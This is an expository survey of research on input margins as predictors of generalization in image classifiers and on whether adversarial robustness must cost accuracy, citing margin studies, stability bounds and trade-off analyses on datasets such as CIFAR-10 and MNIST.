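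### Ranking hundreds of networks

*Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel) tests input margins on 550 image networks from the 2020 competition Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning. The competition divides the networks into eight tasks. Networks within a task share a dataset and a basic architecture but differ in settings such as width, depth and batch size. All of them fit their training images almost perfectly, so the question is which ones do best on new images.

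For each network, they averaged the first-order distance estimate over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. They then compared the networks' ranking by this average with their ranking by test accuracy. Kendall's $\tau$ averaged 0.24 across the tasks, so the margin ordered about 62% of pairs of networks correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The crude distance estimate doesn't seem to explain the weak correlation, because an iterative search based on DeepFool predicted accuracy less well.

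Mouton and colleagues suspected that the nearest boundary point often lies in a direction that doesn't matter for classifying new images. The border pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are black in every training image. A network might change its prediction when they turn slightly grey, but this sensitivity won't affect its test accuracy if the test images have black borders too.

### Constrained margins

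They therefore looked for the boundary only along the directions in which the training images vary most. Principal component analysis finds these directions without using the labels. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to those before it. If the rows of a matrix $P$ are the first few components, the first-order estimate of the distance to a tie with class $j$ becomes

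$$\frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|P\,(\nabla f_y(x) - \nabla f_j(x))\|_2}$$

The denominator now includes only the part of the slope that lies in the chosen directions. Mouton and colleagues plotted the variance of each component in decreasing order and chose the number of components at which the curve bends. This gave between 3 and 8 components per dataset, out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. They then repeated the estimate in small steps toward the boundary and called the result the constrained margin.

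Restricting the input margin to chosen directions can reverse which of two networks has the larger margin. Suppose both networks give an image a logit margin of 10, and the slope of that margin with respect to the input has length 25 in network A and 20 in network B. Dividing the logit margin by the slope's length gives estimated input margins of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. If the part of the slope in the chosen directions has length 1 for A and 2 for B, the constrained margins are 10 for A and 5 for B.

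The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between each kind of average margin and test accuracy. The last column uses distances measured at the first hidden layer instead of the input.

| Dataset and architecture | Input margin | Constrained margin | Hidden-layer margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| SVHN, Network-in-Network | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| CINIC-10, convolutional, with batch normalization | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
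| CINIC-10, convolutional, without it | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Oxford Flowers, Network-in-Network | −0.14 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Oxford Pets, Network-in-Network | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG | −0.12 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 with augmentation, Network-in-Network | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

An average of 0.66 means constrained margins ordered about 83% of pairs correctly. Mouton and colleagues developed the method on only the first four tasks, so the last four are a fair test. On those four, the average was 0.68 for constrained margins and 0.06 for plain input margins. Constrained margins also beat the competition's winning entry on those tasks, as measured by the competition's own score.

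The method does not compare networks of different depths well. In the first CIFAR-10 task, constrained margin was clearly related to accuracy among networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but the relation differed between the two groups.

The correlation between margin and test accuracy depends strongly on the directions in which the margin is measured. In two tasks, Mouton and colleagues measured margins along successive groups of ten principal components, starting with those of greatest variance. The correlation fell steadily for later groups and eventually became negative.

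They call the high-variance directions "high utility", but an ordinary network can't classify new images well from these directions alone. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) reduced CIFAR-10 images to their first 16 components. Standard networks fit at least 99% of the training images but reached only about 43% test accuracy. This suggests another reason why constrained margins work. A close boundary along these directions may be a sign that the network has memorized training images using patterns that don't carry over to new ones. Neither group tested this explanation.

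A large constrained margin is not evidence of robustness, because the true input margin can be many times smaller. The constrained margin is a minimum over fewer possible changes to the input, so it can't be smaller than the true margin.

### Mislabelled training images

Plain input margins did track accuracy in a more controlled experiment, where only width varied within each set of networks. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, trained MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 100 to 10,000 units, and CIFAR-10 convolutional networks of various widths. Average input margins and validation accuracy both rose with width.

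They repeated the experiment after giving wrong labels to 20% of the MNIST training images or 10% of the CIFAR-10 ones. The mislabelled images had small margins, and the margins of correctly labelled images shrank considerably too. Mouton's (2024) doctoral thesis, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, extends this work and concludes that mislabelled data can make a network significantly less robust.

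Part of the reason is that if a network correctly classifies two images with different labels, its decision boundary must pass between them, so neither image's margin can exceed the distance between them. If someone labels a 7 as a 1, a network that fits this label has to separate that image from the other 7s nearby.

But this limit explains only a small part of the variation in margins, about 17% on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10 in the largest networks. Actual margins were about ten times smaller than the limit allowed. On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels also reduced the limit only slightly for most images, so Mouton does not establish exactly how they shrink the margins.

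Replacing some MNIST training images with random noise lowered the average margin but hardly affected validation accuracy. The average fell because the noise images had smaller margins than the real digits. Comparing average margins can therefore be misleading when two networks were trained on different mixtures of clean and corrupted images.

### Class stability

A recent theory relates test error to inputs' average distance from the decision boundary. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) define the class stability $S(f)$ of a classifier as its expected $\ell_2$ input margin over the data, including misclassified inputs.

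Suppose there are $n$ training inputs with $d$ values each, and a finite set $\mathcal F$ of two-class classifiers that all have a stability above $S$. If $\ln|\mathcal F| \ge n$, and under mild conditions on the shape of the classes, the set's Rademacher complexity is at most

$$K\max\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\;\; \frac{\sqrt c}{S}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|}{nd}},\;\; 2e^{-dS^2/8c}\right\}$$

where $K$ is a constant and $c$ depends on the data. With high probability, test error exceeds training error by at most this amount plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. Doubling $S$ halves the middle term, so among equally large sets of classifiers, more stable ones have a better guarantee.

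The bound assumes isoperimetry, which means that any slowly changing function of the input is nearly constant across the data. For a function $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, the requirement is

$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x) - \mathbb E\,g| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

Gaussian data satisfy this condition, as do points spread evenly over a sphere. Among inputs at least $S/2$ from the boundary, the classifier's output can change from −1 to 1 only over a distance of at least $S/2$, so on these inputs it behaves like a function with Lipschitz constant at most $4/S$. Under this condition, a larger $S$ makes such a function closer to constant and less able to match random labels.

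The same argument limits where the bound is useful. The signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, also changes slowly, so it stays close to its average. If all the data come from one isoperimetric source, a classifier with high stability must put nearly every input in the same class. The more relevant case is a mixture of sources, such as one per class, and von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends to mixtures.

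### How many parameters does a stable classifier need?

If we round each of a network's $p$ parameters to a grid of allowed values, the number of possible networks is finite and $\ln|\mathcal F|$ is roughly proportional to $p$. Von Berg and colleagues use this to derive a "law of robustness". Suppose every classifier in the set has a true error of at least $\varepsilon$, for instance because some labels are noisy, and one of them has a training error at least $\varepsilon$ below the lowest true error in the set. With high probability, its stability is then less than

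$$\max\left\{\frac{3K}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\;\; \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\ln\frac{6K}{\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

When $p$ is about equal to $n$, this limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. For stability not to shrink as the dimension grows, $p$ must be of order $nd$. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is $50{,}000 \times 3{,}072$, or about 154 million. This is only a rough guide because the constants are unknown. If real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 dimensions, $d$ should be that smaller number. According to More and colleagues, Bubeck and Sellke had already proved a similar law for functions with a Lipschitz constant.

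The law gives a necessary condition, so adding parameters doesn't guarantee stability. It also doesn't apply if the set contains a perfect classifier.

For infinite sets of networks, von Berg and colleagues replace class stability with the average logit margin divided by the network's Lipschitz constant. They need this stronger condition because a tiny change in the weights can reverse every prediction. For example, changing $w$ from 0.001 to −0.001 in the score $w\tanh(x)$ reverses every prediction, although the boundary stays at $x = 0$.

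One set of experiments used fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. All reached at least 99% training accuracy. Stability was measured by attacking each image at increasing radii until the prediction changed. It generally rose with width and then began to level off, much as test accuracy did. Measures based on the size of the weights tracked test accuracy less closely.

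These results fit the theory but don't test the $nd$ rule, which would require varying the number of training images and the number of input values separately. Stability also doesn't always increase with width. On artificial Gaussian data with high variance, it eventually fell as the networks grew wider.

### Do these results conflict?

The results mostly answer different questions. Von Berg and colleagues compared networks of different widths, as did Theunissen and colleagues, and both groups found that margins and accuracy rise together. The competition networks also differ in many other settings. Mouton split the competition results by setting, comparing only networks that differ in one setting at a time:

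| Setting that varies | Average $\tau$ between input margin and test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether layers get wider or narrower with depth | 0.66 |
| Width | 0.44 |
| Depth | 0.38 |
| Number of fully connected layers | 0.21 |
| Weight decay | 0.21 |
| Dropout rate | 0.14 |
| Learning rate | −0.03 |
| Batch size | −0.12 |

The highest value comes from only two tasks. Among the other settings, the relation is strongest for width and disappears for learning rate and batch size. Even for width, it ranges from −0.06 in one task to 0.92 in another. The theory doesn't predict a consistent relation, because its bound on test error can be loose. A network with a small average margin has a weaker guarantee but may still be very accurate.

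Comparisons of larger networks are inconsistent too. According to Mouton, Su and colleagues found that the more accurate of 18 ImageNet networks were easier to attack, while Rozsa and colleagues found the opposite among eight networks.

### Is there an unavoidable trade-off?

Many researchers have argued that robustness necessarily reduces accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) describes an artificial dataset used in one version of this argument. One feature equals the label, 1 or −1, except in a small share of inputs, where it has the wrong sign. The remaining features are very noisy, with an average of $r$ for one class and $-r$ for the other.

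Suppose the first feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 noisy features with $r = 0.03$ and a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the noisy features gives the right class about 99.9% of the time. But an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.06 moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the accuracy drops to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature keeps its 95% accuracy under this attack. In this example, robustness therefore lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs by about 5 points, however much training data there is.

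Yang and colleagues reply that image datasets don't look like this. In the artificial data the two classes overlap, while images of different classes are well separated. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class:

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Attack radius |
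|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the attack radius, so the allowed regions around two images of different classes never overlap. SVHN has the smallest ratio of distance to radius, about three.

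They then prove that separated classes allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If every input is at least $2r$ from every input of another class, the classifier can assign each input to the nearest class. An attack smaller than $r$ leaves the input less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from all the others, so the prediction can't change.

Building this classifier requires every possible member of each class, but a real network is trained on only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. The distances also don't show whether a test image is closer to training images of its own class than to those of other classes, as a nearest-neighbour rule would require. Bartoldson and colleagues' test with people suggests that some changes within 8/255 alter an image's correct label, so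 a small part of the trade-off may be unavoidable on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for most of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% test accuracy, while a TRADES network had 84.5% accuracy on unmodified test images and 48.6% under a ten-step PGD attack. The TRADES network's accuracy under attack was about 43 points higher on training images than on test images. Adding dropout reduced this gap to 26 points and raised test accuracy to 84.7% on unmodified images and 52.3% under attack. On SVHN, dropout raised another TRADES network's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on unmodified images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. Accuracy and robustness can therefore improve together, although dropout slightly reduced the robustness of PGD training on CIFAR-10.

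### Does the trade-off come from a lack of data?

Prach and Lampert argue that robust classifiers exist but can require far more data to learn. They prove that for any training set size, there are problems where a simple linear rule is perfectly accurate and a perfectly robust classifier exists, but no learning algorithm achieves more than 51% robust accuracy on average.

For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 features that are each 1 or −1, plus one tiny feature whose sign gives the label. An attacker can erase the tiny feature, so a robust classifier must infer the label from the other 22. Those 22 features have about 4.2 million combinations, each with a randomly chosen label. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations, and the classifier can only guess on the rest.

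Real labels aren't random, but CIFAR-10 has a milder version of the same problem. When Prach and Lampert removed the first 512 principal components from the images, only about 2% of the variance remained, yet an ordinary network reached about 85% test accuracy. Small perturbations can overwrite such faint patterns. When they instead removed only components 17 through 512, ordinary training still gave 86% accuracy, but robust training gave only 35% robust accuracy.

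They also found evidence against two other explanations. Their 1-Lipschitz networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, so the networks weren't too small for the available data. The same architecture reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, depending on the training loss, so the architecture doesn't prevent good accuracy on new images.

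If a shortage of data causes much of the trade-off, more data should improve both accuracy and robustness. Both improved when Hu and colleagues added generated images to LipNeXt's training data. But the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, which also rely on large amounts of extra data, are still less accurate on unmodified images than the best ordinary networks.
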